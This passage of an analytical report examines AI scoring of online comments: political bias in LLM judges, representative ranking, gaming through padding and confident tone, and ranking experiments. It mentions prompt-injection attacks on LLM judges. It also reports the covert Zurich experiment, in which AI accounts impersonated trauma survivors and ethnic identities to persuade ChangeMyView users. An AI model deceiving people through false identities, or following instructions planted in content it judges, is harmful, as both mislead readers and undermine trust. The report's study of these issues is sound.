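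*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) found that seven of eight models leaned left in role-played political dilemmas. It also checked the three models that judged the answers. On a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left), the judges gave a clearly left-wing answer an average of 50, a clearly right-wing one −62 and a balanced one 15.5. One balanced answer is weak evidence, and it may have leaned slightly left, but researchers probably shouldn't rely on a language model to confirm that their test pairs are balanced.

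The lean also depends on how researchers measure it. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), models leaned left on a Swiss political questionnaire, but nine leading models were mostly centrist on 48 real referendums. Two of the nine voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. By contrast, the models in *MillStone* (2025) tended to take the "pro" side of debate topics. A model that resists change might overrate arguments for keeping the library's present hours, and a test for left-right bias could miss this.

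None of these studies shows that a model's politics affects its quality scores. A left-wing teacher can mark a right-wing essay fairly, and perhaps a model can too. To find out, researchers could measure a model's position on each topic, have it score equally good arguments for both sides, and check whether it gives higher scores to the side it agrees with.

### Three explanations for a gap

Suppose a site finds that comments for keeping the library open score 0.7 on average and comments for closing it score 0.6. The scoring could be biased, giving lower marks to equally good arguments for closing. Supporters of closing could reason just as well but write in a style the model marks down, such as an angry one. Or they could be giving fewer or weaker reasons in this thread.

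Writing habits differ between political groups. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a study of American social media, the share of negative comments ranged from about 56% in liberal areas to nearly 80% in conservative ones. The share of informative comments averaged between 7.5% and 11%, with no significant difference between areas. A gate that penalised negativity would push down more comments from conservative areas, while one that rewarded information would treat the areas about equally.

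Indirect evidence suggests the gap can also go in the opposite direction. *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments* (2026) found average toxicity scores of 0.215 for people who commented only on conservative channels and 0.252 for those who commented only on liberal ones.

Some styles are also harder for a model to interpret. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) used language-model agents to estimate Swiss lawmakers' positions and compared the estimates with the lawmakers' speeches. The correlation was 0.68 for the Social Democrats but weaker for the more conservative parties. One possible reason is that conservatives hold a wider range of views. Another is that politicians on the right more often describe how things are, while those on the left more often say what should be done, which is easier to classify. A scorer that looks for an explicit demand,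 as coders using the Discourse Quality Index do, might therefore underrate arguments from the right.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) also suggests that style matters. Eight models' judgments about which arguments change minds agreed only slightly with people's, and the disagreement depended on how an argument was written and which persuasive strategy it used, not on the type of claim.

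A site could separate the three explanations by rewriting a sample of comments in one neutral style, keeping the reasons, and scoring them again. If the gap in scores disappears, writing habits caused it. If it remains, the site can ask raters from both camps to judge the rewritten comments. If the raters find no gap, the score is probably biased. If they find the same gap, one side probably argued less well.

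The right response to a gap between two sides' average scores depends on its cause. If the scoring is biased, it needs correcting. If the gap comes from writing habits, the site must decide whether those habits should affect scores. If one side gave weaker reasons, equalizing the averages would overrate its comments.

### Guaranteeing places instead of correcting scores

In all three cases, a page that shows only the highest scores may leave out one side. Ranking by other signals can do this too. In 2021, *Cross-Partisan Discussions on YouTube* found that comments by people visiting the other side's channels were somewhat less likely to reach the top 20. In an experiment by Saltz and colleagues, ranking by quality also changed which party readers thought the comments favoured.

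*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* proposes keeping the scores unchanged and constraining the ranking. Its rule, justified representation, comes from the theory of elections with several winners. Suppose a site has n readers and room to highlight k comments. A group of readers is cohesive if all its members approve at least one comment in common. The highlighted comments satisfy justified representation if every cohesive group of at least n/k readers includes someone who approves a highlighted comment.

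With 100 readers and five places, n/k is 20. Suppose 80 readers want the library open on Sundays and 20 want it closed. The five top-scoring comments all argue for opening, and none of the 20 approves any of them. All 20 approve the time-and-a-half comment, so they are a cohesive group of the required size, and the page breaks the rule.

Suppose the five comments score 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.85 and 0.84, a total of 4.33, and the time-and-a-half comment scores 0.60. Replacing the fifth comment with it makes the page satisfy the rule and lowers the total to 4.09. The price of justified representation is the best total without the rule divided by the best total with it, here 4.33/4.09, or about 1.06.

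The guarantee is weak. If one of the 20 also approved a comment for opening, the original page would have satisfied the rule, even though the other 19 would have nothing they liked. A minority of 40 who all approve the same comment may also get only that one, although a proportional share would be two of the five places. The rule does ensure that no comment is left out if 20 or more readers approve it and approve nothing else on the page.

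In theory, if scores depend only on a comment's text, guaranteeing representation can lower the total score of the displayed comments by any factor, because the comments needed to represent everyone could fill the page and all score close to zero. But if readers fall into g cohesive groups and the page has k places, with g less than k, the highest total score possible without the guarantee is at most k/(k − g) times the highest possible with it. This is because g places are enough to represent everyone, and the other k − g can go to the highest-scoring comments. For five places and two groups, the limit is 5/3, or about 1.67.

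### The test on Remesh comments

The researchers tested the rule on comments about campus protests from Remesh, a service where people answer questions and vote on each other's answers. The test covered two sessions of about 300 people each and ten questions. For each question, the researchers selected eight comments, so a cohesive group needed about 38 people to be guaranteed representation.

They used three scores. Engagement was the number of people who approved a comment. Diverse approval was the lowest of the comment's three approval rates among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants. The third score was the average of Perspective API's seven bridging attributes, which depend only on the comment's text.

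| Score | Questions where the top eight already satisfied the rule | People with no comment they approved, before and after enforcing it | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 3 of 10 | 18% → 5% | 1.05 |
| Diverse approval | 5 of 10 | 15% → 4% | 1.06 |
| Perspective bridging attributes | 10 of 10 | 4% → 2% | 1.18 |

Enforcing the rule lowered the total engagement score by about 5% and the total for diverse approval by 6%. Satisfying it took at most two comments on any question, which left at least six places for the highest-scoring comments.

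Diverse approval broke the rule on half the questions, although it is meant to find comments that appeal across political groups. It gives high scores to comments that all three groups can accept, so it may leave out a comment that a sizeable minority strongly supports.

The Perspective selections satisfied the rule every time, so their true figure was 1. The figure of 1.18 comes from a shortcut the researchers used because finding the best selection that satisfies the rule can take too long on a large site. The shortcut first picks comments to satisfy the rule, then fills the remaining places by score, so it can replace high-scoring comments even when the top-scoring selection already satisfies the rule. A site could avoid this loss by checking the top-scoring selection first and changing it only if it breaks the rule.

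The Perspective result may be partly an artefact of how votes were estimated. Each participant voted on only a few comments, and Remesh's software estimated the rest. The researchers warn that the software may have predicted more approval for long comments, which also tend to get higher Perspective scores. The result also may not hold for the scores sites use after Perspective closes.

### What the rule needs and what it leaves unsolved

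The rule requires data on which readers approve which comments, but not on their politics, ethnicity or dialect. The groups come from the votes, so they can differ between a thread about libraries and one about football. This is an advantage over adding points for writers of a disadvantaged dialect.

However, most sites have poor approval data. Few readers vote, new comments have no votes, and people may "like" a comment because it is funny. If a site fills the gaps with predictions, a minority's representation depends on how well the software predicts that minority's votes. The site must also decide whether n includes every registered user or only people who opened the thread, which changes how large a group has to be to be guaranteed representation.

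The rule guarantees nothing to groups smaller than n/k, and the comment that represents a group may be inaccurate or badly argued. The score still decides which comments get the other places, and the rule doesn't remove any bias from it. The Remesh test only rearranged old comments, so it can't show how readers would react to the new selections.

The rule can't help with comments that nobody has had a chance to approve. If a gate blocks the time-and-a-half comment before anyone reads it, the 20 readers who want the library closed no longer count as a cohesive group unless they all approve some other comment.

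## Raising the score without improving the argument

Bias tests use comments that people wrote without thinking about a score, but once scores decide which comments get read, some people will write to raise theirs. Proposing a different closing day raised the first library comment's AQuA score, whether or not the proposal was good. A regular commenter who noticed that proposals tend to reach the top of the page could put one in every comment. This is gaming, because the score rises without the argument improving. A measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target, a problem economists call Goodhart's law.

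How quickly writers learn to raise their scores depends on how a site uses the scores. If the site asks for revisions before posting, writers find out immediately that their score was too low and can try again. This makes revision requests the easiest use of scoring to game, although their mistakes do the least harm. Ranking gives writers weaker feedback, because a comment can drop in the ranking for many reasons. A site can keep its criteria secret, but then honest writers don't know them either.

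Someone who posts ten times a day has more chances to learn what raises the score than someone who comments once. Gaming would therefore tend to favour habitual posters and paid campaigners, even if everyone were equally willing to do it.

### What sways a judge in the laboratory

In 2017, soon after Perspective API launched, researchers at the University of Washington found that misspelling or breaking up an offensive word could sharply lower a comment's toxicity score. Current language models can usually recognize misspelled words, and misspellings had little effect on the newer scorer that Walsh and Ivan tested. Misspelling is also poorly suited to raising a quality score, because that requires adding something that looks like merit rather than hiding something from a filter.

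*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which language models used as judges were swayed by formatting and by signs of authority, such as references, and marked down expressions of uncertainty that human raters didn't mind. Other researchers reliably reversed verdicts by attacking the judge's prompt. A judge usually receives its instructions and the comment together as text, so it may follow instructions written into the comment that a human moderator would just find strange.

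Tapwal and colleagues also ran their own tests on five small open-weight models. Each model chose between two summaries of a document, which in most pairs said the same thing in different words. The researchers then padded one summary, or made its tone more confident, without changing its content. The table shows how many percentage points this added to the altered summary's share of the verdicts.

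| How the model judged | Padding | Confident tone |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the better summary directly | 4 to 11 | 4 to 11 |
| Considered four listed criteria, then picked | 9 to 14 | 8 to 14 |
| Wrote down evidence for each criterion, then scored from those notes alone | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |

Listing the criteria made both tricks work better, even though one of the criteria was conciseness. Perhaps the list gave the models more criteria under which to credit the added material, for example by treating padding as completeness. A site's staff would probably expect a detailed rubric to make their gate harder to game, so it is worth testing whether it does before relying on one.

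Making the model write down its evidence first helped a lot, but the method may not transfer to comments. A judge can check a summary against the document, but it doesn't have the council's accounts to check a comment about the library. The models were also much weaker than the best current ones, and the study reports no margins of error. Tricks can also stop working. The 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues tested tended to score padded answers lower, so someone who had learned to pad for an older judge would drop in the ranking when the site upgraded.

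### More style, fewer specifics

Surface changes can also replace substance. For *Auditing Counterfire*, Verma, Jaidka and Churina (2024) gave GPT-3.5, now a very old model, evidence to use in writing replies to ChangeMyView posts. One prompt asked only for a convincing reply. Another asked for "justification", with facts, references and common ground, and a third asked for "reciprocity", with questions to draw the reader in. The researchers then scored the replies with IBM's automated argument-quality service.

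The plain replies scored 0.74, the reciprocity replies 0.75 and the justification replies 0.81. But both styled versions shared about half as many words with human-written replies to the same posts (0.17 on a standard measure of overlap, against 0.33 for the plain version). Word overlap is a crude measure, since a good reply can use different words, but Verma and colleagues also conclude that the styled replies contained fewer specific details. If they are right, the prompt that asked for evidence raised the score even though the replies contained less evidence.

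Verma and colleagues then collected 10,000 rankings from 1,879 people, who preferred the human-written replies. Those replies had an average rank of about 2.2 (lower is better), compared with 2.6 for GPT-3.5's justification replies and 2.9 for its reciprocity replies. They take this as a sign that IBM's scores may not reflect what readers prefer.

Their figures only partly support this. They don't report IBM scores for the human replies, so it is unclear whether the service would also have ranked those higher. Of the two machine styles, the one with the higher IBM score also got the better average ranking, although they write that readers liked it less. The study shows that a model can score well on IBM's scale and still rank below people, but it doesn't show that the scale ranks replies in the wrong order.

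Commenters are more likely to ask a model to improve a draft than to write a reply from scratch. *CLEAR* (Huber and Niklaus, 2025) studied how models improve student essays and very short arguments. The models used longer words, shortened the essays by 5% to 37% on average, and made the very short arguments about 40% longer, so a typical comment would probably grow. Llama 3.1, the strongest model in the study, merged sentences three to eight times per essay and kept the writer's structure, sometimes adding headings.

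Llama 3.1's rewrites didn't repair the reasoning. One essay claimed, with little explanation, that GPS trackers could confuse self-driving cars into driving down stairs, and the model neither explained the claim nor removed it. When an essay cited references, the model sometimes invented more. Language models still gave the rewrites higher marks for persuasiveness and coherence in almost every case. Two human reviewers who didn't know which version was which also preferred the rewrite 79% of the time, although they agreed with each other on only 66% of the texts.

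The reviewers were responding at least partly to a real improvement, since clearer writing is easier to follow. But a cogency score shouldn't rise when the reasons stay the same, and it should fall if the model has invented a source.

### Gaming on live sites

Documented cases of people gaming an automated argument score are hard to find, perhaps because few sites have used one for long. The closest direct evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers. Its software blocks questions that are mostly code until the user adds some explanation, and some users have got past it by typing filler. This shows that ordinary users will get round a quality check that keeps them from getting an answer. But this check only measures the form of a post, so it is much easier to satisfy than one that evaluates what the text says.

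The evidence from essay grading is indirect. Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, worked with students to build a program that produced fluent nonsense from a few keywords, and automated graders gave its essays high marks. Because he built the program to expose the graders, the results don't show whether students exploited this weakness. The graders he tested also predate large language models, which would recognise most such nonsense.

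### The r/ChangeMyView experiment

In the best-documented case of machine-written argument on a live forum, a University of Zurich team used AI accounts to reply to posts on ChangeMyView for a study between November 2024 and March 2025, without telling anyone. This is indirect evidence about gates, because ChangeMyView doesn't score comments automatically. But its users do judge whether an argument worked, by awarding a "delta" to comments that change their view.

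The team's extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how language models wrote sixteen possible replies to each post. An LLM judge, the kind of software a site might use to screen comments, then compared them in a knockout tournament to choose which one to post, and an account posted the winner after a short delay.

Choosing the highest-scoring of many drafts raises a score even when the drafts are no better than anyone else's comments. Suppose a site highlights the top 10% of comments, and each draft independently has a 10% chance of qualifying. The chance that at least one of sixteen drafts qualifies is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. Drafts by one model resemble each other, so the real chance would be lower, but still well above 10%.

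Picking the highest-scoring of several drafts does tend to produce a better comment, but quality improves less than the score does. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of sixteen drafts scores on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If the score has a correlation of 0.48 with human judgement, like the best ranking in Ocampo and colleagues' study, the expected gain in quality as people judge it is 0.48 × 1.77, or about 0.85 standard deviations, which is roughly half the gain in score.

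The team assigned posts at random to three versions of the system.

| Version | What the model had to work with | Replies that earned a delta (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Personalisation | The post and guesses about its author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% (13–25%) |
| Generic | The post alone | 17% (12–23%) |
| Community aligned | Training on comments that had earned deltas before | 9% (5–14%) |
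| Human commenters | | 3% (2–3%) |

The comparison with people is weaker than the comparison between versions because nobody assigned posts at random to human commenters. The human figure also includes hurried one-line replies as well as careful ones. The team replied to 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because it dropped posts that had since disappeared. Even so, the generic version did better than about 96% of the forum's experienced persuaders, which careless human replies can't easily explain. The version trained on past successful comments did worst of the three, so copying their style apparently did not explain the results, although that version also used a different mix of models.

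In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the AI comments after moderators released them. About 75% appealed to outside sources, 65% to experience and 43% claimed an identity, such as a profession or an ethnic group. In earlier studies of the forum, most human replies made no claim to authority. A language model labelled the comments, and some of its labels seem generous, but the moderators' own examples clearly show the pattern.

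*META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Such false identities are a problem for the wider, Type II standard of deliberation because it gives credit for stories. A gate that credited the parent's comment about homework in a cold flat would also credit the same comment if the story were invented, since nothing in the text would show the difference.

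The moderators' main objection was that nobody had consented. The forum bans undisclosed AI, and they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. They also objected to the profiling of users from their posting history. Partway through, the researchers had switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without going back to the ethics commission, and the moderators objected to that too. The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had read every comment before posting it, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules.

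The university formally warned the lead researcher, but considered the risks minimal and the insights too important to suppress. The moderators replied that OpenAI had recently studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone. Jaidka and Ahmed recount that Reddit banned the accounts and that its chief legal officer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* (2025) reported that Reddit was also making formal legal demands.

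The university's defence considers harm to the people who read the comments. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, points to a different harm. She says people may no longer trust that they are talking to people, and that the forum can't work without that trust. I find her point stronger, because a real survivor who posts on ChangeMyView now has to overcome suspicion that the experiment helped to create.

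### When fluent reasoning costs nothing

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which people exchanged messages with either a human or an AI, without being told which. The AI changed their minds more than the human experts did. Anyone with a phone can now produce a well-organised argument for any side in seconds, without having thought about it.

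Polished writing used to be a sign that the writer had thought about the issue, because it took effort. Suppose half the people commenting on the library have thought about the issue and half haven't. If 80% of the thoughtful ones write polished comments and only 20% of the others do, then 80% of polished comments come from people who have thought about it. If everyone then gets a chatbot and those rates rise to 90% and 80%, only 53% of polished comments come from thoughtful people, barely more than their share of all commenters. A quality score that relies on polish would therefore lose most of its value even if nobody were trying to game it.

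Hacker News, a technology forum run by the investment firm Y Combinator, responded with a formal rule against AI-written comments. Its moderators had never allowed such comments, but one moderator, who posts as dang, had been reluctant to add a rule while the situation was changing so fast. The rule took effect on 11 March 2026, according to AIToolly (2026), and covers AI editing as well as writing: "Don't post generated comments or AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans" (Hacker News' *Guidelines*).

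The ban on AI editing is the contentious part because it seems to hurt people who write English as a second language. Dang argues that it protects them. He had seen users attack people who had only used ChatGPT to fix a comment's grammar, and he wanted to warn other vulnerable users. Another user replied that moderators only notice AI editing when it goes badly. If most edited comments pass unnoticed, the rule penalizes many harmless edits because of a few bad ones. Both could be right, but second-language writers still risk criticism, either for their grammar or for using a chatbot to fix it.

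LessWrong, a forum with many members who work on AI, is more permissive. It allows AI text of any quality in a labelled, collapsible section, as long as the comment makes sense without it.

LinkedIn ranks suspected AI content lower. In July 2026 it added a button for reporting posts that seem like "AI slop" and removed its own tool for enhancing posts (Fortune, 2026). *LinkedIn cracks down on AI-generated comments* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in November it extended the effort to comments, using classifiers to push suspected AI comments down the default view. LinkedIn says it objects to content without original thought, not to AI as such, according to Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop*. Its classifier therefore has to judge quality by detecting original thought in a few lines of text.

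LinkedIn reports that views of slop comments fell by more than 20% in testing. TechCentral.ie reports a 40% drop for posts, after more than a million reports from users. Both figures measure views of whatever LinkedIn has classed as slop, so if the system wrongly flags a thoughtful comment and buries it, the lost views count as a success. The Decoder notes that nobody outside the company knows how often this happens. An earlier LinkedIn measure penalised clichéd, AI-like language. A writer could avoid that penalty by removing the clichés without adding any ideas, while someone who had always written in clichés would be penalised.

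### Whether gaming is harmless if comments get better

A site doesn't need to care why people write good comments when the only way to raise the score is to do what the score is supposed to measure. Good answers to objections were very rare on the debate websites that Wachsmuth and colleagues studied. If a gate rewarded such answers and people began writing them just to be seen, readers would still benefit.

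The evidence on rewriting suggests that it often improves an argument's prose without fixing its reasoning. Huber and Niklaus's reviewers preferred the rewritten versions, even though the weak reasoning remained. This can leave readers worse off, because a bad argument is easier to recognize when it is badly written.

More persuasive text isn't necessarily more accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Training the models to persuade increased their persuasiveness by up to 51%, and prompting them to persuade increased it by up to 27%. *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) explains that the models persuaded people by giving them many facts, some of them fabricated. A scoring gate that rewards evidence without checking it would reward fabricated facts too.

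Covert persuasion may do less damage than the Reddit figures suggest. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), chatbots covertly argued against their users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. People who post on ChangeMyView have asked for counterarguments, so they are probably easier to persuade than most. But gaming a gate can do harm even if it changes nobody's mind.

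Places at the top of a page are limited, so each comment that rises by gaming pushes another one down. If everyone has a model polish their comments, the order stays much the same and the time spent polishing is wasted. If only some people do, the others lose places even though their comments are no worse. In a discussion about a library, for example, a parent who writes "our flat is too cold to sit still in" on a phone between jobs may rank below someone who has never been to the library but used a model to polish their comment.

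Before a site turns on a gate, it can use a matched-pair test to measure how much polished wording alone raises scores. Its staff could have a language model polish a large sample of real comments without changing the reasons, then score both versions. If the polished versions score much higher for cogency, the gate is rewarding polish that anyone can now get free from a language model.

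## Randomised experiments with ranking and highlighting by quality

Randomised experiments can test how people respond when the highest-scoring comments go to the top of the page. Readers might trust the discussion more or just find it longer, and writers might take more care or not notice the ordering. A matched-pair test can measure what raises a comment's score before anyone uses the gate, but it can't measure these responses.

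Only a few published experiments seem to have used a quality score in this way. The main ones ranked or highlighted comments and didn't block any.

### First impressions of a re-ranked page

Saltz and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a decision a newspaper might face. They recruited 500 American news readers through dscout, a user-research platform, and kept 460 usable entries. Each person scrolled through ten comments on a New York Times list of the city's best restaurants, then ten on an opinion piece called "The Politics of Delusion Have Taken Hold". A control group saw comments in the site's own order. Each of the other three groups saw the ten comments that scored highest for one quality: constructiveness, curiosity (asking questions to understand) or personal stories.

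On the politics article, ranking by constructiveness or curiosity improved most of the ratings. The table gives the averages.

| Question about the politics comments | Control | Constructiveness | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is a newcomer to get hostile replies? (1–5) | 4.53 | 4.14 | 4.16 |
| How confident are you that others would treat you with respect? (1–4) | 1.75 | 2.04 | 2.07 |
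| How informative are the comments? (1–4) | 2.13 | 2.69 | 2.65 |
| How trustworthy is the information? (1–4) | 1.89 | 2.35 | 2.33 |
| How interesting are the comments? (1–4) | 2.21 | 2.63 | 2.59 |

Researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value is below .05. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the ranking had no effect. Every difference from the control group in the table meets this threshold except the one for respect under constructiveness (p = .08).

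The paper reports a significant effect of the curiosity ranking on respect but gives the p-value as .38, almost certainly a misprint for the .038 in its appendix. The averages also support .038, since the gap of 0.31 is about 2.7 times its standard error, which is far too large for a p-value of .38. The paper's title still slightly overstates the results by saying that both rankings significantly increased respect, when only the curiosity ranking did. This hardly matters, though, because the other ranking fell just short of significance and the two rankings' averages differ by only 0.03.

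The gains were between about a third and a half of a standard deviation, which is large for a change in the order of comments. People who saw the improved pages still thought a newcomer was "somewhat likely" to get hostile replies and were "not very confident" of being treated with respect. They were no more likely than the control group to say they would read the comments on a similar article in future.

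Ranking by personal stories made no significant difference to any rating on the politics article, where some readers saw emotion or bias in the stories. On the restaurant list, however, ranking by stories or by constructiveness made the comments seem more informative, because readers wanted to know what other people's meals had been like. Ranking by curiosity did worse there than the other two, since questions don't help readers choose a restaurant. A site that used one quality score for every section could therefore improve some sections and not others. The parent's comment about homework at the library is a story in a political debate but also a report on a local service, so readers' response to it is hard to predict.

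Many participants complained about long comments, especially in the constructiveness group, where the comments were typically longest. Some admired how much thought had gone into them, but one participant found it "a little exhausting to read it all". This may be one reason the better ratings didn't make people keener to come back. A site could try limiting how much of each comment it shows at first, or choosing the shorter of two comments with similar scores.

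The constructiveness group also thought commenters had a more favourable attitude to Republican voters, rating it 2.62 out of 5 compared with 2.24 in the control group (p = .033). Both ratings were below the neutral answer of 3, so commenters still seemed unfavourable to Republicans. Ratings for Democratic voters didn't change significantly. The ranking may have replaced some insults with arguments. It may also have selected more comments by Republicans, but the study doesn't report the commenters' politics.

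The experiment's biggest weakness is that it used only one set of ten comments for each ranking of each article. With 460 readers, the averages for those particular pages are fairly reliable, but a single very good or very nasty comment could have moved a page's ratings. Testing the ranking itself would take many articles. The baseline is also unclear, because the paper describes the order of the control comments both as the one the site displayed and as reverse-chronological. Newest-first is an easy order to beat, since nobody has selected the comments. Participants also spent only a minute or two with a mock-up that had no reply threads or "like" counts. The researchers worked for Jigsaw, which had built the classifiers.

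### Highlighting by score and highlighting at random

In *Supporting Online Discussions*, Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2025) studied people taking part in a discussion, whereas people shown a mock-up can only give their opinion of one. They recruited 1,356 Germans, with an average age of 52, to a simulated citizens' assembly on adhocracy+, an open-source participation platform. For ten days in July 2024, participants discussed in small groups whether Germany should legalise active euthanasia or restrict the sale of alcohol.

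In some groups, the platform used AQuA, the weighted sum of twenty features, to pick up to three "top comments" and showed them above the rest on a green background. Other groups saw three top comments that the software picked at random, and a control group saw none. The idea of highlighting top comments came partly from an observational study that had linked the New York Times's hand-picked comments to better discussion.

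The random picks make this experiment useful. Suppose the newspaper running the library debate highlights three high-scoring comments, and the comments that follow are better than those in a thread without highlights. Writers may have learned from three good examples, or they may have taken the green label as a sign that somebody was paying attention, in which case highlighting any three comments would have worked. Comparing highlights with no highlights measures both effects together. Groups with random highlights get the label without the selection by score, like a placebo group in a drug trial, so the difference between them and the AQuA groups measures what the score adds.

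| Average | Chosen by AQuA | Chosen at random | No top comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed that the platform marked top comments (1–7) | 5.81 | 5.90 | 3.05 |
| Thought AI was supporting the discussion (1–7) | 4.20 | 4.50 | 3.80 |
| Comments written per person | 9.40 | 9.58 | 9.16 |
| Satisfaction with the discussion (1–7) | 5.71 | 5.63 | 5.63 |
| Perceived civility (1–7) | 6.84 | 6.83 | 6.77 |
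| Perceived rationality (1–7) | 5.67 | 5.49 | 5.51 |

People clearly noticed the highlights, but the last four rows show no significant differences. Participants who saw random picks suspected AI at least as strongly as those who saw AQuA's picks. So the score had no detectable benefit for the 791 people in this comparison.

One possible reason is that civility was already so close to the maximum of 7 that it could not have risen much. Paid panel members discussing an assigned topic may also have written few bad comments, and if most comments in a group are decent, three random ones will be nearly as good as the best three. AQuA's errors would further narrow the gap between the random comments and those it ranked highest, since some of the models whose scores it adds up are inaccurate.

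The study could also have missed a small benefit. Perceived rationality was 0.18 points higher with AQuA's picks than with random ones. If the three groups were equal in size, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about 0 to 0.36. The group sizes printed beside these results add up to 827 instead of 791, so they seem to belong to a different comparison. The true interval is probably wider, because people in the same small group were rating the same discussion. Behrendt and colleagues mention that a more targeted analysis found some differences in the AI's favour, but they hadn't specified those comparisons in advance and leave it to future studies to test them properly.

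All the ratings are participants' impressions, and a discussion can improve without anyone noticing. In a preliminary analysis of the comments themselves, the euthanasia discussions were better in groups with top comments than in groups without them, but again it didn't matter whether the top comments were picked by AQuA or at random. If the full analysis confirms this, the improvement came from the label rather than from AQuA's selection.

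The same experiment tested a second tool, a pop-up that showed participants a comment and asked if they wanted to reply. The software tried to choose a comment that contradicted the participant's view. People in these groups wrote about 13 comments each, compared with 9 in the control group, and thought that participants responded to each other more. Randomly chosen comments worked about as well on both measures. Asking people to reply seems to have mattered more than choosing an opposing comment. However, the comparison is less clear because the model that identified opposing comments was right only 74% of the time in tests.

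This does not mean that a newspaper should highlight comments at random. A random pick is rarely embarrassing in a civil group of volunteers, but in an open comment section it could put an insult at the top of the page. A score that did no more than prevent this would be useful.

### Whether good comments lead to good replies

Stronger evidence that writers respond to what they read comes from a ranking that didn't use a quality score. Berry and Taylor (2017), in *Discussion quality diffuses in the digital public square*, analysed a test on large public Facebook Pages in summer 2016. When someone opened a post, Facebook occasionally assigned them at random to see its comments either newest first or ranked by "social feedback" from other users. The test covered 25.9 million people and 6.7 million posts.

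Berry and Taylor ranked comments by social feedback and used a quality score only to measure the results. Professional raters had marked 100,000 comments from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant that a comment contributed to the conversation. A classifier then learned to predict which comments would reach 3. Ranking by social feedback raised the average predicted quality of the comments people saw from 0.2 to 0.45. The comments those people then wrote were 50% more likely to be high quality (a rise from 20% to 30%, for example). People didn't write significantly more comments, but they "liked" more.

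A ranking could improve replies by discouraging people who usually write bad ones. Berry and Taylor tested this among users who had written at least ten comments in the two weeks before the experiment. Whatever the quality of their earlier comments, these users wrote better ones under social feedback and commented about as often as before. So the ranking seems to have improved what people wrote without changing who took part, at least among frequent commenters. Berry and Taylor think readers picked up a social norm from strangers, much as people drop less litter in a clean street.

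However, the improvement may not reflect better arguments. Many Facebook comments consist only of a friend's name, which sends the friend a link to the post. The classifier rates these comments low and few people like them, so pushing them down accounts for part of the improvement in what people saw. If readers who saw fewer bare names also posted fewer, the quality of replies would rise without anyone giving better reasons.

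This could help explain why the Facebook test found an effect and the German one didn't. Facebook's newest-first comments were poor enough that ranking them more than doubled the predicted quality of what people saw. The German groups' discussions were already civil and reasonably argued, and the label appeared whether or not the comments deserved it. The Facebook test was also large enough to detect tiny effects, and it measured what people wrote rather than what they thought of the discussion.

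### Six months on Facebook, Reddit and X

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest experiment to rank posts and comments with Perspective API's bridging attributes. It tested whether a different ranking would make Americans less hostile to the other party. Volunteers installed a browser extension that could change what they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, which included a presidential election. The 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week got either the platforms' normal rankings or one of five alternatives.

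Two of the alternatives used Perspective scores and only changed the order of posts and comments. "Uprank Bridging" sorted them by their average score on six of the seven bridging attributes, including reasoning, compassion and respect. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" used the same average but subtracted points for attributes such as insults, threats, stereotyping and moral outrage. The other three algorithms added or replaced posts, for example with news from reliable sources.

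Reasoning counted for only a sixth of the average, so this wasn't a test of ranking by argument quality. Suppose the first library comment, which gives two good reasons for Sunday opening, scores 0.9 for reasoning and averages 0.18 on the other five attributes. Its overall score is 0.30. The empty thank-you note might score 0.1 for reasoning but average 0.46 on the others, because it expresses respect and sympathy. Its overall score would then be 0.40, placing it above the comment that gives reasons.

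The team had also planned to include nuance, but dropped it because the classifier responded mostly to comment length. The Remesh test of representative ranking used all seven attributes, including nuance, which is another reason to suspect that its Perspective scores favoured long comments.

The main outcome was affective polarisation, how much more warmly people feel towards their own party's supporters than towards the other side's. The table gives changes relative to the control group in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks the significant ones.

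| Outcome | Uprank Bridging | Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | All five algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective polarisation | −0.015 | −0.042* | −0.027* |
| Quality of user experience | −0.025 | −0.016 | −0.038* |
| Trust in other people | +0.025 | +0.097* | +0.062* |

The new algorithms reduced polarisation very slightly, by 0.027 standard deviations. At that size, a random person who had used one of them would be less polarised than a random person from the control group about 50.8% of the time. Stray and colleagues also express the effect as a fall of 1.5 degrees in a gap that averaged 40 degrees on a 100-degree "feeling thermometer". They note that the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, which makes the fall equivalent to around two and a half years of growth. However, the thermometer result on its own just misses significance (p is about .06), so the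 true fall could be anywhere from nothing to three degrees.

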